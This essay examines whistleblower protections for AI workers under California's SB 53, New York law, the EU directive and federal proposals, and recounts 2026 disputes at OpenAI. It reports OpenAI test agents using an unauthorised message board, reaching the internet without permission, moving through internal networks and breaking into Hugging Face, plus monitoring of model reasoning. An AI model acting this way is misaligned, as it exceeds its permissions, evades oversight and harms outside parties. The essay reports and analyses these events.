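Others leave because they don't want to take part, whatever effect leaving has. *Why I left Google DeepMind* is a first-person account of a 2026 resignation over a Google contract whose restrictions the writer considered even weaker than OpenAI's. The writer could no longer stay "in good conscience". Arguments about influence don't refute this reason for leaving, because someone can reasonably refuse to help with a project that will go ahead regardless.

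People who care mainly about results can probably best decide whether to stay by looking at their own record. A researcher whose objections changed a decision in the past year has a good reason to stay, but the reason is much weaker for one whose reports go unanswered and whose work mostly helps the next model ship. Before resigning, either researcher should send a written report through the internal channel, since the company will still have it after they leave, and should have a lawyer read the exit papers before signing anything.

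## How the law protects AI whistleblowers from retaliation

Suppose the electricity supplier's engineer emails the transcript about skipped meals to a manager, and the launch slips by a month. Six weeks later the supplier cuts some jobs, including the engineer's. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid. Some laws forbid retaliation, which means dismissing, demoting or otherwise harming a worker because they reported a problem or refused to do something.

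### What the worker has to prove

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for certain reports, called protected disclosures. Whether a report qualifies depends on who made it, what it was about and who received it. A law may cover employees but not contractors, or reports to a regulator but not to a newspaper.

The supplier must also have known about the report. An email to a manager proves that it did. Using an anonymous form makes retaliation less likely, but someone who used one may struggle to prove retaliation, because the supplier can reply that it didn't know who sent the report.

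The engineer then has to show harm. Losing a job or a bonus clearly qualifies, but a dull assignment or a missing invitation may not. Finally, the engineer must show that the report caused the harm. If the engineer proves all this, a court can order remedies such as reinstatement, lost pay, damages or legal costs.

Causation is usually the hardest part of a retaliation claim to prove, because managers rarely write down that they dismissed someone for complaining. An engineer has to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as good appraisals until the complaint, or colleagues with worse records who kept their jobs. The company holds most of the documents and can often cite a genuine performance problem, since an engineer who spent weeks raising concerns about a chatbot has probably missed a deadline.

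The outcome can therefore depend on who has to prove what. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the supplier would have dismissed the engineer anyway over missed deadlines. Under an ordinary rule, the engineer must show that the report probably made the difference, and would lose because the chance that it did is only 40%. Under several American whistleblower laws, the engineer only has to show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. Courts don't put a number on that standard, but it is well above 50%, so 60% would probably fall short and the engineer would probably win.

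Even a rule that favours whistleblowers doesn't make their cases quick. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, lost his job in 2012 after telling his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his research. A jury found for him in 2017. An appeal court threw out the verdict because he hadn't proved that UBS meant to retaliate, but in 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously held that he didn't have to prove this. In 2025 the appeal court ordered a new trial because of a separate fault in the jury instructions.

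### Dangers that break no law

The United States has no general law protecting private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has instead passed laws for particular industries and kinds of wrongdoing, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. Courts in 47 states fill some of the gaps by protecting employees from dismissal for reporting violations of state public policy, according to Transparency International U.S. (2025).

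Most of these protections apply only to reports of lawbreaking, as the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter complained. For example, there may be no law against releasing a model that seems able to attack company networks by itself. One federal law does protect employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, whether or not anyone has broken a law. But *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that it covers only people who work for the government.

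Legislators can close the gap by protecting reports of danger directly. They can also make a company's safety promises binding, so that staff may report a broken promise as a violation. Securities law already offers limited protection. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, AI staff can sometimes use the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform, when a listed company breaks securities law in marketing its technology or attracting investors. A false claim to investors about safety testing might qualify. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so an engineer who told only a manager would have to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley.

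### California's SB 53

California has used both methods. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The electricity supplier licensed its model from someone else, so SB 53 does not protect its engineer.

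The protection for reporting danger applies to "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include losing control of a model, if this injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. It isn't clear how many staff the definition covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, suggests that a court could read it to include anyone who works on information security, or only the safety team members who deal with catastrophes.

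A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

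- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A model that might injure 50 people falls just below the threshold. A model that might kill hundreds in unconnected accidents also falls below it, because no single incident would be large enough. LawAI also notes that a cyberattack directed by a human doesn't count, however large.

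Under SB 53, the employee may tell California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law doesn't protect someone who tells a journalist.

Staff outside the safety teams benefit more from the other half of the law, which requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and make no materially false statement about its compliance. California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the government or a manager. Someone in marketing who reports that the company skipped a test its framework requires is therefore protected, and doesn't need to estimate how many people might die as a result.

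Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company has to give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and each quarter it must share reports with its officers and directors, except those the report accuses. LawAI points out that an employee may use the channel in "good faith", but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause", a stricter test. Nothing explicitly stops the company from trying to find out who made a report. An honest employee with little evidence could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under this part of the law.

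SB 53 provides fairly strong remedies and uses the rule on proof that is more favourable to workers. A judge can grant an injunction, such as an order to keep someone in their job, if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other staff into silence, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

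The state's penalty for retaliation is up to $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than eleven minutes. The penalty for breaking SB 53's transparency rules is up to $1 million.

### The late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. Amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025, shortly before the bill passed, restricted its special protection to employees in safety roles and narrowed what they could report. The San Francisco Public Press compared the versions and found that several early supporters regretted the change. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said a whistleblower would now need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage.

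Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against companies, and that Encode took seriously developers' wish to protect their trade secrets. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said he couldn't recall the reasons for the late changes. He called the bill the first law he knew of to protect reports about safety practices that might be legal. The Public Press replied that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways had protected such reports for years, and covered contractors too.

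SB 53 covers danger from a "foreseeable and material risk", so a covered employee can warn about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The newspaper went too far in claiming that the law leaves staff unprotected until harm has occurred. Rosenberg's complaint about the threshold is stronger. The employee needs a reasonable basis, though not proof, for believing that casualties could exceed 50, which is very hard to judge for a danger nobody has seen before.

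### New York and the European Union

New York protects more people with an older and more general law. Since January 2022, section 740 of its labour law has covered current and former employees and many individual contractors in any industry. They may report an activity that they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI reads that phrase as covering significant harm to even one person. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, but must usually try to tell the employer before going to a public body.

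Section 740 also protects a worker who objects to such an activity or refuses to take part in it, which SB 53 doesn't do. Section 740's weakness is that an employer has a defence if it acted on other grounds, and the law doesn't require clear and convincing evidence of those grounds.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the Public Press, the state will rely on its existing law to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Once the RAISE Act is in force, whistleblowers will also be able to report breaches of it.

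In the European Union, whistleblower protection depends on reporting a breach of law, and the AI Act has expanded what counts as a breach. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 gave member states until December 17, 2021 to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, with two more years to require reporting channels at companies with 50 to 249 workers. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that act, and it has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission opened an online reporting tool for AI in November 2025, so people who used it in the first eight months had to rely on its confidentiality or on another EU law that covered their report.

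The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale harm to public health or safety. A developer that ignores good evidence of such a danger may well be breaking the law, and an employee can report it as a breach. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches that have occurred or are very likely to. However, some of the act's duties for other high-risk systems start later, and companies can't breach them until then.

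The directive covers contractors, job applicants, volunteers, shareholders and board members, as well as relatives and colleagues who might suffer because of the report. Its rule on proof is the most favourable to workers. Once someone shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted for justified reasons.

Under the EU whistleblower directive, people may report inside the company first or go straight to a public authority. The directive also protects public disclosure if earlier reports produced no appropriate action in time, or if the danger to the public is imminent. A whistleblower in Paris can therefore sometimes go to the press with legal protection that a colleague in San Francisco lacks. Each country implements the directive through its own laws, so the details differ. An employee based in California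 probably can't use these laws against an American employer.

### Proposals in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would set a national standard closer to New York's. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill on May 15, 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and contractors of almost any business, so the electricity supplier's engineer and staff at a developer too small for SB 53 could both use it.

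These workers could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues describe the bill as protecting anyone who discloses such a danger, but its wording is slightly narrower because it refers to a failure to respond. When a worker gives the first warning, the company hasn't yet had a chance to respond. A sympathetic court would probably still protect that worker, but Congress could easily remove the doubt.

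Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department made no final decision within 180 days. The bill's procedure and rule on proof come from an aviation whistleblower law, which requires the employer to provide clear and convincing evidence. That law also gives workers 90 days to file the first complaint, a deadline that someone looking for a new job could easily miss.

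A worker who won their case would get their job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration, a private process that keeps many employment disputes out of court and public view.

In an assessment for AIWI and another non-profit, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) found that the bill already meets most of what strong AI whistleblower law requires. But a company's confidentiality agreement can still deter someone who doesn't know that the law would override it. An SEC rule therefore forbids companies from even imposing agreements that impede reporting to the commission, and one penalty under the rule reached $18 million. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues want the same approach for AI. They also want Congress to cover unpaid outside testers, who can lose access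 to a model when they find something embarrassing. Finally, they want the law to state that taking back equity counts as retaliation, because a court might otherwise treat shares in a private company as too speculative to value.

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so the amendment has a better chance of a vote than a standalone bill.

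The Great American AI Act, a draft from a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives, would also protect whistleblowers. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists double back pay, reinstatement and legal costs as remedies for employees and contractors, but describes the protected act as reporting "a violation of federal AI law". If the final text matches that description, it would not protect people who report dangers that break no law. The draft would also require large frontier developers to follow a safety framework, so protected reports could include breaches of that framework, as they can in California.

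For three years, the draft would override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. General employment laws such as New York's section 740 would survive, but at least a large part of SB 53 probably would not, and California staff could lose their special protection for warning about a catastrophe. Transparency International U.S. made a related objection to an earlier plan to override state AI laws, saying the plan would leave whistleblowers with "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presents the draft more favourably, as raising the leading state rules against retaliation to a national standard, but the summary makes that doubtful for reports of danger.

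None of these proposals was law as of December 6, 2026. The Senate sent Grassley's bill to a committee on the day he introduced it. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists more than 200 amendments to the defence bill, including one from Grassley and Coons, that the Senate ordered to "lie on the table", which means they wait until someone calls them up. Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act for comment on June 4, before formally introducing it. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee session on another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, with new language on containing AI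 systems.

### Three cases under four laws

Suppose a large frontier developer plans to release a model next week, although tests suggest that it can break into company networks on its own. An engineer warns a manager. A product manager refuses to launch it. A contractor who helped with the tests tells an independent assessor, an outside organisation that the developer has given access to the model to judge its safety. The developer dismisses all three.

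The table assumes that they work where each law applies and that Congress has passed Grassley's bill as he introduced it.

| Worker | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer warns a manager | Protected if in a safety role and the feared damage is large enough | Probably protected | Protected if the warning concerns a breach and counts as an internal report | Protected |
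| Product manager refuses to launch | Refusal not protected | Refusal not protected | Refusal not protected | Protected |
| Contractor tells an assessor | Not protected | Probably not protected | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |

The engineer's protection under SB 53 depends on their job. Someone who runs the security tests is almost certainly a covered employee, and an autonomous cyberattack is one of the listed dangers, so protection would depend on whether the engineer could reasonably expect more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 serious injuries. To be protected, an engineer who builds the payment page would have to report a violation instead, such as a launch that breaks the company's published framework. In some EU countries, telling a manager privately may not count as using an internal reporting channel, so it would be safer to repeat the warning through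 the official one.

The product manager has both explained the danger and refused to launch. The explanation may be a protected disclosure, but outside New York the developer can argue that it dismissed the manager for not doing the job. The burden of proof helps the manager somewhat, since under SB 53 or the federal bill the developer would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the manager for the refusal alone. However, a written refusal to carry out an instruction might provide that evidence.

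California's general whistleblower law protects an employee who refuses to take part in breaking the law. The product manager could rely on it to refuse a launch that would violate the developer's framework. California doesn't protect the refusal if the framework permits the launch or doesn't mention the danger. The electricity supplier's product manager would have even less protection there, because no law requires the supplier to have a framework.

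Congress has gone further for railways. Federal law protects rail workers responsible for inspecting or repairing safety equipment if they refuse to authorise the use of that equipment when it is hazardous, provided the danger is imminent and there is no time to remove it in another way. A similar clause for AI would give legal backing to the people a company trusts to approve launches. Without one, a company can still strengthen its product managers' position by giving them written authority to stop a launch. They could then argue more convincingly that managing risk is part of their job, which SB 53 requires of a covered employee, and the company would find it harder to call a refusal insubordination.

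SB 53 excludes the contractor's disclosure on two grounds, since it doesn't cover contractors and an assessor isn't on its list of recipients. According to LawAI, the law doesn't protect assessors from retaliation either. The federal bill covers the contractor, but protects disclosures only to the government, Congress, a supervisor, or someone working for the employer who can act on the problem. An assessor paid by the developer might just fit that last description. In the EU, this could be protected only if the developer had made the assessor part of its internal reporting channel, because the disclosure is neither a report to an authority nor a public one.

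This is odd, because an assessor may understand the test results better than anyone in government. *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning*, published by Politics and Rights Review (2026), argues that the law should protect a warning whichever channel it goes through. That seems right for assessors, at least where the developer has already given them access to the model. Until the law changes, the contractor would be safer reporting the same facts to the Commission's AI Office if in the EU, or telling a supervisor first if in New York.

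### What employers want to protect

Employers have good reasons for some secrecy. A frontier developer's test results may show how to make a model help with a weapon or an attack, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without its safeguards. A well-meaning employee who sends such material to the wrong person could cause the harm they wanted to prevent. Trade secrets matter too, because a company that can't keep its training methods from rivals has less reason to pay for developing them.

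Employers also worry that someone who expects to lose their job could file a safety report in bad faith and then blame the report for the dismissal. A rule that requires clear and convincing evidence from employers makes honest dismissals riskier, especially for a small company that keeps poor records. Under SB 53, however, an injunction doesn't stop a developer from dismissing someone for unrelated conduct.

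The law already limits the harm that reports could do by exposing sensitive information. California exempts staff reports under SB 53 from public records requests, and officials must consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing them to other agencies. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. Like most whistleblower laws, it therefore does not cover people who report a danger they don't suspect is illegal. The EU directive protects people who disclose trade secrets when they reasonably believe it is necessary to reveal a breach, but does not change the rules on classified information.

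These concerns justify limiting who may receive sensitive information and how much of it a report contains, but they are a poor reason to limit who may report. A contractor's letter to the attorney general exposes no more of the developer's secrets than the same letter from an employee. Gandhi is right that a larger group will make more unfair reports, but it will also notice more dangers, and the Public Press notes that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

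The employers' objection is strongest against protecting disclosures to the public. AIWI wants the federal bill to protect these disclosures when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Under those conditions, Congress could protect a warning that a danger exists but not the publication of technical details that the public doesn't need. A researcher would then be protected for telling a newspaper that a model had failed a weapons test, but not for posting the test's questions and answers.

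### Fraud whistleblowers and the effect of rewards

The best-known evidence on what happens to such employees comes from research on corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who had brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases that the economists could attribute to someone outside top management, more than the SEC or the auditors did.

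Although they had exposed serious fraud at large companies, 82% of the employees the study could name said that the company had dismissed them, pushed them to resign or significantly changed their duties as a result. Some had to move to another industry or town. The figure is based on at most a few dozen people and relies on their own accounts of why they were treated this way. It also leaves out employees whose bosses quietly fixed the problem.

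The economists also compared healthcare with other industries. An American who reveals fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, usually between 15% and 30%. Such cases are common in healthcare because the government pays for so much treatment. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% of those in other industries. The economists found no sign that the rewards produced more frivolous lawsuits. The rewards may not explain the whole gap, because healthcare differs in other ways, such as having billing records that give employees unusually good evidence. Still, the size of the gap suggests that employees are more likely to report fraud for a payment that makes up for a lost career than for compensation after retaliation.

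Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers whistleblowers rewards. Reward schemes for reporting fraud would be awkward to copy because they pay a share of the money the government recovers, and there is nothing to recover when an engineer prevents a catastrophe. Rewards would have to come from fines for breaking safety rules. If California paid 10% to 30% of a fine, the range the SEC uses, the maximum SB 53 penalty of $1 million would produce a reward of $100,000 to $300,000. That is less than the $400,000 of unvested equity that a dismissed researcher could easily lose. The Great American AI Act draft allows fines of up to $1 million a day, so at the same percentages a 30-day violation could produce a reward of $3 million to $9 million.

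A daily fine would also reward whistleblowers for waiting, because their payment grows while the danger continues. Congress could avoid this by paying a fixed sum for an early report that proves correct. It would have to decide what counts as correct when the company fixes the fault and no harm occurs.

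## What happened when OpenAI staff raised objections

OpenAI's written rules leave the final decision on a release to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, so nearly everyone who objects has to persuade someone more senior. Staff also had reason to be wary of criticising the company, since until 2024 its exit agreements threatened the equity of people who wouldn't promise to keep quiet. Three safety disputes between OpenAI and its staff became public in 2026.

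### The vice president who opposed adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would remove some of ChatGPT's safety restrictions. Users could make its replies friendlier and more human-like, and "verified adults" could have erotic conversations with it, The American Bazaar reports. OpenAI later planned to launch this "adult mode" in the first quarter of 2026.

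Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed "Adult Mode" because she was worried about users' well-being and children's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed ‘Adult Mode’ for alleged discrimination* (2026). TechSpot reports that an OpenAI advisory council on well-being and AI had also asked the company to reconsider the release. Altman defended the plan as a way of treating adult users like adults.

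OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in January, after a leave of absence, saying she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She told the Wall Street Journal that this was "absolutely false". Landymore, a writer for Futurism, reports that OpenAI denied her departure had anything to do with concerns she had raised at the company.

The timing looks bad for OpenAI, but a company that receives a credible discrimination complaint must act on it, whatever the accused executive thinks of its products. OpenAI also has a decent reason to keep its evidence private, because the complaint involves a second employee. Its personnel files might settle the matter. For example, Beiermeister's case would be much stronger if an executive who supported adult mode had faced a similar complaint and kept their job.

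In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. By then the company had moved close to Beiermeister's position on the product, but that isn't evidence of why it had dismissed her two months earlier. If she had held the authority to stop the launch and used it, overriding her would have left a dated record. Without such a record, outsiders can't tell whether her objection influenced her dismissal or the decision to shelve the product.

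### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. On September 29, the New York Times reported that two employees had warned top executives months earlier. In emails the newspaper saw, they worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring the capabilities or security of its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), The Straits Times' republication of the story. The employees said that OpenAI took no extra security measures as a result.

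Outside researchers found flaws that exposed staff messages, internal code and users' chats, and told the Times that OpenAI at first dismissed their reports. OpenAI said that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

Employees also said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman wasn't closely involved, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story. OpenAI's release rules give Altman the final say on a launch, but this danger arose during testing, before anyone had to decide whether to launch.

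OpenAI's investigation found further signals that staff had missed or underrated. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Sabin's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an Axios article on the company's longer technical report. The "agents" are copies of a model working through tasks on their own.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
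|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the board |
| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to agents using the board to move through the network | On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation |
| July 4–8 | The agents' activity knocked out an internal service | Security staff closed one known route and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed |
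| July 19 | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs |

The agents broke into Hugging Face after the evaluations resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, three days before an alert led OpenAI to stop the runs.

On June 27, on-call staff, rather than Altman or Brockman, decided whether to stop the evaluation. The staff seem to have had the power to stop it but thought the alert didn't justify doing so, much as the crew of the Deepwater Horizon thought their pressure test had succeeded. Giving more people that power might not have changed the outcome. The on-call staff needed to know that another team had seen related behaviour a month before, and OpenAI hasn't made clear whether they knew.

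Stopping earlier might not have been enough either. OpenAI's account implies that it interrupted its cybersecurity evaluations in early July and restarted them once the service was working again. OpenAI admits that it didn't yet understand the wider implications of the message board and the internet access. So the decision to restart was at least as important as the decision in June not to stop. The offshore drilling rules require someone to determine that the danger has passed before work resumes, whereas OpenAI had repaired the damage without finding out what had caused it.

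The company wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as Sabin quotes it, but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have". The second wording is the more serious admission because it accepts that staff ought to have acted on the signals they already had.

Whether the two employees' warning would have prevented the breach depends partly on what monitoring they wanted. OpenAI already had software reading the written reasoning of many models in training and of most coding agents its staff used, but didn't run it on the evaluations that led to the breach. The company says the monitors it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October, after replaying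 the events, OpenAI put the warning time at more than 30 hours.

These replays probably overstate what the monitors available in spring would have caught, because OpenAI had since improved the monitors using what it learned from the breach. The spring versions might still have caught enough. It also isn't certain that the emails concerned the same tests. The executives were worried about releasing models on time, but the model mainly responsible for the breach was for research and OpenAI never intended to release it.

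The emails may eventually reach a court, where a warning about poor monitoring would be useful evidence that someone foresaw a problem. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, predicted that the Times story would be "Exhibit One" if anyone sued OpenAI over harm caused by its agents. California sued in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

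Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review in September that the hacks were accidents during the testing of experimental models on his watch. He said the known cases came from one cluster of activity in May and June that involved the same few models and flawed testing procedures that OpenAI had since dropped. But *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the article, reports that on the day of the interview OpenAI disclosed another escape to the internet, the first since it had taken preventive measures. Chen's explanation accounts for the faulty tests better than for how executives answered the people who had questioned them.

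### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

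The three replied on October 8 with a four-page public letter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They addressed it to the board's safety committee and two of the company's advisory bodies. They denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its new Astra model, which The Information had reported on in September, and denied any improper dealings with METR. They also urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models and to keep its promise to let independent assessors work inside the company.

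Each of them reported a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and IT never completed her request to remove it. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) quotes Balesni as saying that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

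OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports the company's claim that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In the same statement, which ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also quotes, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

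The three describe different conduct, so OpenAI could have been right about one of them and wrong about another. According to Koch, Wang says she opened the executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. If that is true, dismissal seems harsh. Korbak's case is harder to judge. An assessor's contact has to decide many times a day what to pass on, and could do the job well while breaking a rule about what needs approval. Much depends on how clear that rule was and whether colleagues followed it.

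*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information involved in the alleged breaches concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That would be sensitive at any company, especially one whose own agents had recently broken into its systems. OpenAI also reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Many people use that setting for ordinary privacy, but it means that OpenAI can't check what the researchers wrote and the researchers can't use the messages to clear themselves.

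Beiermeister had opposed a particular product, but these three seem to have been doing assigned safety work that involved contact with outsiders. They made their clearest public objection in the letter, after their dismissal. Even if OpenAI did punish them for sharing safety information, the law might not help them much. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations.

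In late September, two days before OpenAI dismissed the researchers, Brockman signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of four commitments by AI companies that President Trump called "morally binding". One was to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Koch and two co-authors, who between them have worked at a frontier developer and supported AI whistleblowers, argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for doing so.

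That criticism is fair if Korbak's account is right, but the accord alone doesn't settle the matter. A company can welcome an assessor and still insist on deciding what the assessor sees, in which case the assessor may never learn about the problem that most needs attention. Also, neither the assessor nor a dismissed employee can enforce a moral promise.

Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman on October 29. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and wanted a promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They complained that OpenAI's August 31 reply to an earlier letter had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring. In all, they sent 11 sets of questions,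 with answers due by November 13.

A letter like this has no legal force. Nolan reports that California's attorney general had already issued OpenAI an investigative subpoena, which does have legal force, and that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Those inquiries are more likely than the letter to produce documents, although they concern AI safety and security incidents more than the treatment of staff.

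### Telling retaliation from misconduct

Four dismissals in a year, all of people connected with safety or product policy, don't by themselves establish a pattern of retaliation. Suppose a company dismisses 3% of its staff each year for ordinary reasons, and 200 employees have openly raised safety concerns. About six of those 200 would lose their jobs even if nobody retaliated. If the company also pushed out one objector in twenty for objecting, the total would be about 16. An outsider who has read about four cases can't tell whether the company is retaliating, because the press reports only some of the dismissals and nobody publishes the number of objectors.

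A fair comparison would also include people who broke the same rules without raising concerns. OpenAI's explanation would be more convincing if it had also dismissed a salesperson who shared similar information with a customer, but its treatment of Korbak would look much worse if it had only warned that person. The company has records of such cases, but the researchers may need to sue to obtain them.

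The three wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and Wang warned those who remained that "you could be next". They have an interest in saying so and no longer work there, but the effect is plausible whatever OpenAI's motive was, and even if its investigation was scrupulous. Someone who deals with METR the following week knows that the company dismissed a colleague in a similar job but not exactly which action led to the dismissal, so the safest response is to tell METR less.

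OpenAI could reduce that fear without publishing anyone's personnel file. It could list what staff may tell an independent assessor without asking, what needs approval, and who must answer requests within a day or two. An anonymous staff survey, repeated after the dismissals, would show whether people had become less willing to speak.

### The pause and the new monitoring

OpenAI slowed its work after the Hugging Face breach. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which models learn by earning rewards, on the latest models it intended to deploy. By August 26 it was slowly restarting some research under new controls, but its largest planned run was still on hold. It also delayed its Astra model.

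In a second announcement, on the last weekend of September, OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models. A spokesperson said training would resume only when the company was confident that additional safeguards were in place. OpenAI was also reviewing records of its agents' activity back to January, and announced that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. By late October the pause covered training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the House Democrats' letter.

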